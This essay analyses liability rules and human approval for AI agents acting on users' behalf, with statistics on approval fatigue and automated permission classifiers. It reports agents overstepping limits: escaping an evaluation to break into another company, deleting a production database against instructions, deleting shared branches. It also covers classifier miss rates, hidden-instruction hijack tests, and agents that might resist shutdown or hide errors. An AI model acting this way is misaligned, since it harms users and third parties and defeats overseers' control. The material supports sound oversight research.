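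AP2 provides evidence, which can be hard to assemble. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines asking an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars without buying it, but the agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a genuine order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a verifiable trail across the different companies' systems.

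Even a complete trail wouldn't settle every dispute. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, separates proof that an agent took certain actions from proof that those actions satisfied the user's mandate. C's log might prove that it deleted 50 records, but the parties could still disagree about whether anyone had asked it to.

### Why a larger bond is awkward

Raising C's bond from 500 dollars to 10,000 would protect the company even if A and B had no money. But under Tomašev and colleagues' escrow rules, a challenger has to match the bond, so anyone challenging C would also have to put up 10,000 dollars. A fairer rule would let the challenger post less, perhaps enough to deter frivolous claims.

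Bonds also tie up money. Holding $10,000 for 30 days at 8% annual interest costs about $66, and C's operator would need a separate bond for every open job. If the chance of a wrong deletion were one in 1,000, insurance would cost about $10 plus the insurer's expenses.

The challenge period might also end too soon. The company might not notice that a customer's record is missing until the customer calls three months later. If a deleted record has no backup, the bond or insurance has to last as long as the mistake could reasonably go unnoticed.

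### When nobody can restore the data

Suppose the company in the example has a working backup, and restoring the records costs 300 dollars. C's 500-dollar bond covers that, so the company recovers fully without a guarantee from A. Without the backup, the same mistake costs 10,000 dollars, and the bond covers a twentieth of it. This is the strongest argument for stricter firebreaks on irreversible tasks. When restoration is impossible, the company has to rely on compensation or prevention, and the loss may be far more than the agent at fault can pay.

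Whether a task needs a firebreak depends on the size of the loss that remains. A trivial task doesn't need one even if it is irreversible, but a task whose failure would close the support desk for two days might, even if the failure is reversible.

Tomašev and colleagues don't say what would make a firebreak stricter. One sensible version would let A accept liability only if A's operator first proved it had the money or insurance to cover the worst plausible loss. Otherwise, A would have to halt. The operators in the last two rows of the table couldn't have proved this, so A would have halted before C deleted anything.

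However, a payment can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a customer's medical history or the loss of the only copy of a family's photographs. For such tasks, halting to ask the human is better than accepting liability, because the human can still refuse. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) recommends separate confirmation for actions that include irreversible transfers, deleting important data, and medical or legal communications. The next section discusses whether the human will review these requests well.

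When the agent halts, it asks the user, even though the harm may fall on somebody else. A company can consent to losing its own data, but not on behalf of a customer whose medical history might leak.

Accepting liability also leaves outsiders unprotected, because a firebreak is a term in a contract they aren't party to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face hadn't delegated anything, so no firebreak in OpenAI's delegation chain would have given it a claim. Outsiders have to rely on the general law. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards.

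### What the law already provides

Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal (the person it acts for) for the subagent's conduct. A firebreak lets A either get fresh authority or accept liability, whereas a human agent needs the authority and also bears the responsibility. Existing law therefore protects the principal better in this respect.

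In another respect, it gives less protection, because an agent's ordinary duty is to act with care, competence and diligence, and a careful subagent can still cause a loss. If C took every reasonable precaution and lost the records anyway, A's operator might owe nothing, whereas full liability would cover the loss. Blycha and colleagues would narrow this difference. They argue that published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable, so an operator can't excuse itself by saying its agent behaved unpredictably.

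The delegator also has duties to outsiders. As principal, it is generally bound by a subagent's authorized acts, so someone who deals with the subagent may be able to hold the delegator to the result. In that case, the firebreak determines only who reimburses the delegator.

All this law assumes that the agents are people or firms. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of whoever uses them, so "A is liable" has to mean that a person or company behind A is liable. Blycha and colleagues note a similar result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), where a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) warns that it is uncertain how agency law will adapt to systems that learn, modify themselves or act autonomously.

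The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), by contrast, lets an injured person claim directly from the manufacturer of a defective product, and from the maker of a defective component, without proving negligence. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right. For a consumer, this can be better than a firebreak, because the claim doesn't have to pass through A and B.

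But the Directive covers fewer losses than a firebreak would. Only natural persons can claim, so the company in the example would get nothing. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Among Tomašev and colleagues' examples of irreversible tasks, a bad trade causes purely economic loss, which the Directive excludes. An email that reveals someone's account details breaches their privacy, which doesn't by itself create liability. A deleted database is covered if it held somebody's private photographs, but not if it held a company's customer records.

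Reversibility also matters under the Directive. According to its recitals, losing data doesn't automatically count as a material loss if the victim can retrieve it at no cost, for example from a backup.

### When the party at fault can't pay

C's operator has only 500 dollars to lose, which affects how careful it will be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that can't fully pay for the harm they cause. Someone who can pay in full would choose the level of care that minimises

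cost of care + probability of harm × harm.

Someone with fewer assets than the harm minimises

cost of care + probability of harm × assets,

because nobody can collect more than that. Shavell concluded that such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

Suppose a 20-dollar check would cut C's chance of a wrong deletion from 2% to 0.4%. The check prevents 0.016 × 10,000 = 160 dollars of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But it saves C's operator only 0.016 × 500 = 8 dollars, so the operator skips it. The operator would need at least 1,250 dollars at stake to break even on the check.

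A firebreak can correct this if A's operator is solvent. If the operator stands to lose up to 8,000 dollars, the check saves it an expected 0.016 × 8,000 = 128 dollars, so it has good reason to pay for the check or insist that C perform it. If the operator has only 1,000 dollars, the check saves it an expected 16 dollars, and it skips the check too. A firebreak at an operator with so little money therefore neither compensates the company nor makes the mistake less likely.

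Voluntary insurance won't solve the problem, because full cover for C would cost at least 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 dollars a job, while going without costs its operator 10 dollars on average. Shavell noted that people who can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to insure against it. The company or the law would therefore have to require insurance. The insurer would also have to see whether C performs the check, because otherwise C's operator pays the same premium either way and saves 20 dollars by skipping it. An insurer that can see the check can cut the premium from about 200 dollars to 40, so the operator will spend the 20 dollars.

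### Whether liability can deter software

One objection is that none of this affects the agent that makes the decision. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that a human operator acts knowing a bad decision could end a career, while a model has no career or professional standing to protect. Engineers can retrain the model or shut it down, but he regards this as engineering feedback, and the threat of it doesn't deter the model when it acts.

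Giving agents something to lose would be an unwise way to fix this. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. An agent that cared about its bond might likewise have a reason to hide a wrong deletion until the challenge period ended.

Liability can affect what an agent does through its operator, who cares about the money and decides what the agent can do. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, provided that liability leads to controls before the agent acts. Otherwise, it matters mainly after the damage. An operator that faces a 10,000-dollar claim can pay for the check, pass on only the permissions that B needs, or refuse to delete anything without a backup. These measures would work even if the model had no information about its operator's liability. But an operator can avoid the pressure by putting each agent in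 a separate company with almost no assets, so the firebreak needs proof of funds.

### Who takes the blame

Firebreaks might also move blame onto people who couldn't have prevented the loss. Tomašev and colleagues borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

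The option to halt could easily create one. Suppose A asks a clerk for permission to "continue with the records task". The clerk can't see which records C will delete and has 30 other requests waiting. The clerk approves, and A's operator has the clerk's signature. Bara's named owners run a similar risk because they answer for outputs they aren't required to read.

This is a reason to limit how far an approval shifts the loss. It should do so only if the human had the relevant facts, enough time to consider them and a real power to refuse, and only for risks that the request disclosed. A clerk who knowingly approves a deletion without a backup has accepted that nobody can restore the records, but not the risk that C will delete the wrong ones.

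Another proposal, from Zhang and Xu, would place liability on whoever was best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It covers agents that operate inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. The provider would be responsible for the agent's actions outside its authority, the platform for negligent security, and the user for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. Insurance, bonds and escrow would support these rules. Zhang and Xu present their approach as a useful principle and acknowledge that their economic model doesn't lead to a single liability rule.

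The principle is attractive, but it leads to awkward results in the example. C was best placed to avoid deleting the wrong records, but it can pay only 500 dollars. The company was best placed to keep a backup, so applying the principle strictly might leave it with much of the loss.

Suppose a backup costs 50 dollars and would reduce the loss from 10,000 dollars to 300. With a 2% chance of error, it reduces the average loss by 194 dollars. If A guarantees everything, the company may not pay for the backup, because A's operator would get most of the benefit. A's operator can avoid this by making a tested backup a condition of its guarantee.

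The two approaches are compatible if the firebreak determines whom the company claims from and the parties then divide the loss according to who could have prevented it. That way, the company gets its money without investigating the whole chain. A's operator also has a reason to choose subcontractors carefully, which the company can't do if it doesn't know who they are.

Full liability might make some services too expensive to offer. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should hold deployers strictly liable, and warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if firms couldn't manage or insure the risk. That seems like the right result for a deletion with an expected loss of 200 dollars and a fee of 20 dollars. It is more worrying for useful tasks whose risk nobody can estimate, because insurers may refuse to cover them at any price.

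### Firebreaks in use

No deployed system appears to use a liability firebreak as Tomašev and colleagues define it. Blycha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no technical and legal infrastructure yet allocates liability for agents across organisations in real time. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, but it still needs empirical testing.

AP2 has something like the option to halt. If a user's agent has authority to buy concert tickets and three kinds of seat meet the conditions, the merchant can insist that the user choose. But AP2 doesn't require any agent to accept full liability for the agents below it. The first version was designed to hold a user, merchant or card issuer accountable in most cases, and it left each payment network to write its own liability rules.

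Credit cards come closer to the option of accepting liability. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A cardholder can dispute a charge with a bank that can afford to refund it, instead of pursuing an unknown seller. But the refund covers only the purchase, so a company whose 300-dollar contractor had destroyed its records might recover the 300 dollars and still have to claim the other 10,000 from somebody else.

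## Whether human approval before irreversible actions works

At a liability firebreak, an agent that won't accept liability has to stop and ask a human. This protects the delegator only if the human notices a bad request and refuses it. People seem to do this badly when requests are frequent and look routine, so the protection depends on which steps need approval and what the human sees before answering.

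### Three views of the human's role

LaPosta (2026), in *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary*, takes the strictest view. He would let AI systems advise, but they could take irreversible actions only with "human-held keys", which are approval tokens that people keep outside the software running the model. The support agent could list records to delete, but the database would delete nothing until a person supplied the token.

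A system could earn irreversible authority only by crossing what LaPosta calls the consequence boundary, which requires three properties:

- *Persistent identity:* the same accountable unit still exists after a restart, a rollback or a new deployment.
- *Internal tension:* the system keeps to its constraints under pressure, without reminders.
- *Internalized consequence:* a violation leaves a penalty that the operator can't erase without a trace.

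To test the second property, LaPosta suggests writing 30 prompts that tempt the system to break a rule, wording each one five ways, and running each wording three times from a fresh start, for 450 trials. If the system never broke the rule, that would show only that it does so less than about 0.7% of the time. Even that figure assumes the trials are independent, and five wordings of one prompt hardly are. He calls the numbers provisional and expects high-stakes fields to need more trials.

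He himself argues that people check a fluent, helpful system less and less as they come to rely on it. This over-trust is a problem for the keys, because a key prevents the agent from acting alone but doesn't prevent a busy clerk from supplying the token every time without checking the request.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants people to approve agents' actions at defined checkpoints. The first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asked for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework lists reversibility among the factors that affect how severe an agent's mistakes can be. For example, an agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't easily take back an email to an outsider. Version 1.5, published in May, adds that reviewers may be approving by habit if they rarely reject or change anything,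 or if they answer very quickly.

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. A reviewer may need to edit an agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it, and might have to justify a high-risk decision in writing. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

The framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied similar ideas to its own IT requests. Dayos scored each kind of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

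| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with audits afterwards |
| Moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent, after an engineer approves |
| High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | People only |

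Dayos therefore uses approval for the middle tier and doesn't let its agent take the least reversible steps. Its first tier looks too permissive, though. If the agent wrongly gives someone access to salary data, Dayos can withdraw the access, but that person may have read the data before the audit.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes the least restrictive view. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people don't have to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. It advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but LaPosta and IMDA don't propose approving every action either.

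The disagreement is sharper over steps that nobody can undo. Someone watching an agent pay 200 refunds can stop it after ten, but nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes a second. A person can stop the deletion only if something makes the agent pause first.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers' software, and data from Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying records, so Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10 and judged whether a human was involved and whether the action was reversible.

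Claude estimated that 73% of the customers' tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's labels on data they could read, its "no human" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes identified a human who wasn't there. Even when a human was in the loop, they may not have approved the action.

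The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in the sample. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions daily. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. The share of irreversible calls is probably much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails.

The two percentages also don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a human in the loop. Since 27% of all calls had no human involved, all 8,000 irreversible calls could in principle have been unsupervised. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex goals, where a mistake might be harder to spot, compared with 87% for the simplest.

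In data through early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that these users may have had harder tasks. People have given Claude more freedom since the data were collected.

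Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on individual and team plans began using auto mode by default in August. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces most requests for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure is for Claude Code, so it doesn't replace the 73%, which came from customers' own software.

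### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Neither rate proves that people approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

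The testers had little reason to worry, because the code wasn't theirs and they were working in a test environment. People protecting their own customers' data might do better. The study also comes from a company that was about to replace manual approval with its own classifier. Still, the effect is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people tiring of being asked.

Low catch rates change the earlier calculation of when a review pays for itself. The table uses the same 2% error rate, $1,000 loss and $5 review cost.

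| Reviewer | Errors caught | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 1.00 dollar |
| All testers | 13.6% | 2.72 dollars |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 3.40 dollars |
| Clerk in the earlier example | 80% | 16.00 dollars |

A review is worth five dollars only if the reviewer catches at least 25% of the errors. On these figures, the testers' reviews would lose money even though the deletion is irreversible. The reviews would be worthwhile if a wrong deletion cost 10,000 dollars, but most wrong deletions would still go ahead. Each would also have a clerk's approval on record, making the clerk easy to blame.

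People give some requests more attention than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 3% rejection rate for permission requests. But it does show that the same users will read a proposal and push back when the question seems worth their time.

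Users also turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If an agent asks too often, users may therefore turn off approval entirely, even for the few steps that need it.

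Relying on users to keep the risky steps for themselves doesn't seem safe either. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students completed 16 tasks on a website that managed posts and users. Some had only the ordinary interface, some could also use an AI assistant, and some were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

How much the students delegated didn't vary significantly with whether a task involved reading, creating, updating or deleting. Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in their use of the assistant. Only three of the tasks were deletions, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and nothing real was at stake, so the study can't rule out that people are more careful with data they care about. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that its staff will delegate drafts and do the deletions themselves. It can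 set the database to require approval for a deletion, whether a person or an agent starts it.

### Three incidents

When the Replit agent deleted a production database in July 2025, the only barrier described was the user's instructions, which the agent could ignore. For this reason, IMDA recommends using access controls instead of relying on instructions. An approval request might also have worked, because a user who had just forbidden all changes would probably have noticed a request to delete the database. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so the user needed a way to check that without asking the agent.

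The other two incidents come from inside Anthropic. In one, described in Anthropic's account of its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and deleted them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on one computer. If Claude had asked only for permission to run the delete command, the user might have approved out of habit. A request with the warning "these branches are on the shared server, and your colleagues use it" would have prompted the user to consider whether to delete the shared copies. Any colleagues who happened to have downloaded the branches could have restored them.

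In the third incident, which Anthropic described in August 2026, a gate worked because the classifier flagged Claude's commands before they ran. During a long session, Claude had tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of expensive processors. If the jobs saved their progress regularly, they would have lost only the work done since the last save, but someone would still have had to restart everything, and the jobs would have finished late.

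A gate would have helped in all three cases, but each needed a different kind. The database needed a block that the agent couldn't override, the branches needed a better approval question, and the training jobs needed a check that was still effective hours into a session.

### Automated reviewers

Auto mode's classifier is the best documented check of this last kind. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. Anthropic built it with a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

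| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping that were missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that were missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

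The second stage makes auto mode less annoying but also less safe. That trade is reasonable for ordinary commands, but for irreversible steps a company could keep the first stage's verdict and send whatever it blocks to a person. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, that person would have at most eight requests to read per 1,000 calls.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to spot. Adding a routine human approval step after the classifier would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

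Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual-approval ones, auto mode would have had slightly more harm per session.

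Outside tests of auto mode had mixed results. Apollo Research, a safety firm, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic's resulting changes cut the classifier's miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded in auto mode, but only about two in 2,160 (0.09%) succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves were already resisting almost all of these attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode doesn't check every file edit.

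Delegation makes automated review harder because the orchestrator's instruction looks to a sub-agent like the user's. A sub-agent told to delete 500 records therefore appears to have full authority. To address this, Anthropic runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. This second check can only warn the orchestrator, which is too late if the sub-agent has already deleted the records.

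Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Agents that stop when something is missing

An agent that recognises it isn't ready to act could also pause before a tool call, name what is missing and take a specific step to get it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this informed abstention and distinguishes three reasons to pause.

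| What is missing | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when two employees are called Sarah | Asks which Sarah |
| Confirmation of the current state | The agent has restarted a server but can't tell whether it is running | Checks again, then hands over to a person |
| Authority | The next step commits the company to a payment | States exactly what it will do and asks for approval |

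One objection to common tests of agents is that they reward guessing. When a user could mean more than one Sarah, an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing.

In a test of this approach, seven models received 120 simulated requests that an agent shouldn't carry out yet and 24 that the user had clearly authorised. The requests concerned staff records and computer servers. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to be careful, and in another, separate software checked each tool call before it ran. The table shows the share of dangerous requests blocked, followed by the share of authorised requests carried out.

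| Model | No safety policy | Careful prompt | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |

With the careful prompt, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised requests. With separate checks it carried out 22, but that version's prompt also had an added instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed. This instruction alone might explain much of the recovery. The version without a safety policy wasn't neutral either, because its prompt included an instruction not to delay.

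The blocking rates may understate how much the checks protect. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the rates never reached 100% because the agent sometimes declined on its own and called no tool, so the software had nothing to block. If they are right, many of the apparent misses did no harm.

Abstention works best when the agent or its software can detect missing information, such as the customer's identity in a deletion request. It wouldn't catch an agent that has confused a father with his son, because every required field would be filled in and the agent would register no uncertainty. Someone has to check the evidence for the match to catch that error.

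### Fewer requests, and what they cost in time

Asking people only about irreversible steps makes sense if they catch more when they see fewer requests, but the evidence for that is indirect. The testers did better early in a session, but still caught only about 17%, which isn't enough to justify a five-dollar review of a 1,000-dollar deletion. A company would also have to identify the irreversible steps accurately. In the replay of recorded agent runs described earlier, a guard that sorted actions by reversibility asked for approval about as often as one that asked before every change.

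What an approval request contains probably matters as much as how many requests there are. The support agent could combine its 40 doubtful deletions into one plan that shows, for each pair, the two records side by side and the reason for the match, along with the date of the last tested backup. The clerk could then strike out individual pairs. Such a plan is closer to the plans that Claude Code's users often reject than to the commands they nearly always approve.

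To test whether human approval works, the company could plant a few bad deletion requests among the real ones and set the database to ignore them if approved. IMDA's measures can't distinguish a careless reviewer from a reliable agent, since both lead to few rejections. Planted requests would reveal a careless reviewer because the company knows they should be rejected.

Researchers have measured the delays less well than the errors. Anthropic expects the classifier to have a small effect on the speed of tool calls, but *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives no figure. Teams that use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but they chose to adopt it and may differ in other ways. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, checking the state of a server took up to five attempts half a second apart, or about 2.5 seconds. A person could take seconds to answer at a desk, or a whole night if the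 agent works while everyone sleeps. Delegating may not save time in the first place. Dizon and colleagues found that the AI assistant reduced clicking and scrolling but made no significant difference to how long the tasks took.

A fair trial would randomly assign people who manage real customer records to one of four arrangements: approving every change, approving only irreversible ones, leaving approval to a classifier, or working with an agent that asks when something is missing. Half of each group would have a tested backup. The experimenters would plant one wrong deletion per person at an unpredictable time and record whether anything stopped it, how many correct deletions were held up, and how long the work took. They would need about 170 people in each group to reliably distinguish an arrangement that stops 17% of the wrong deletions from one that stops 30%.
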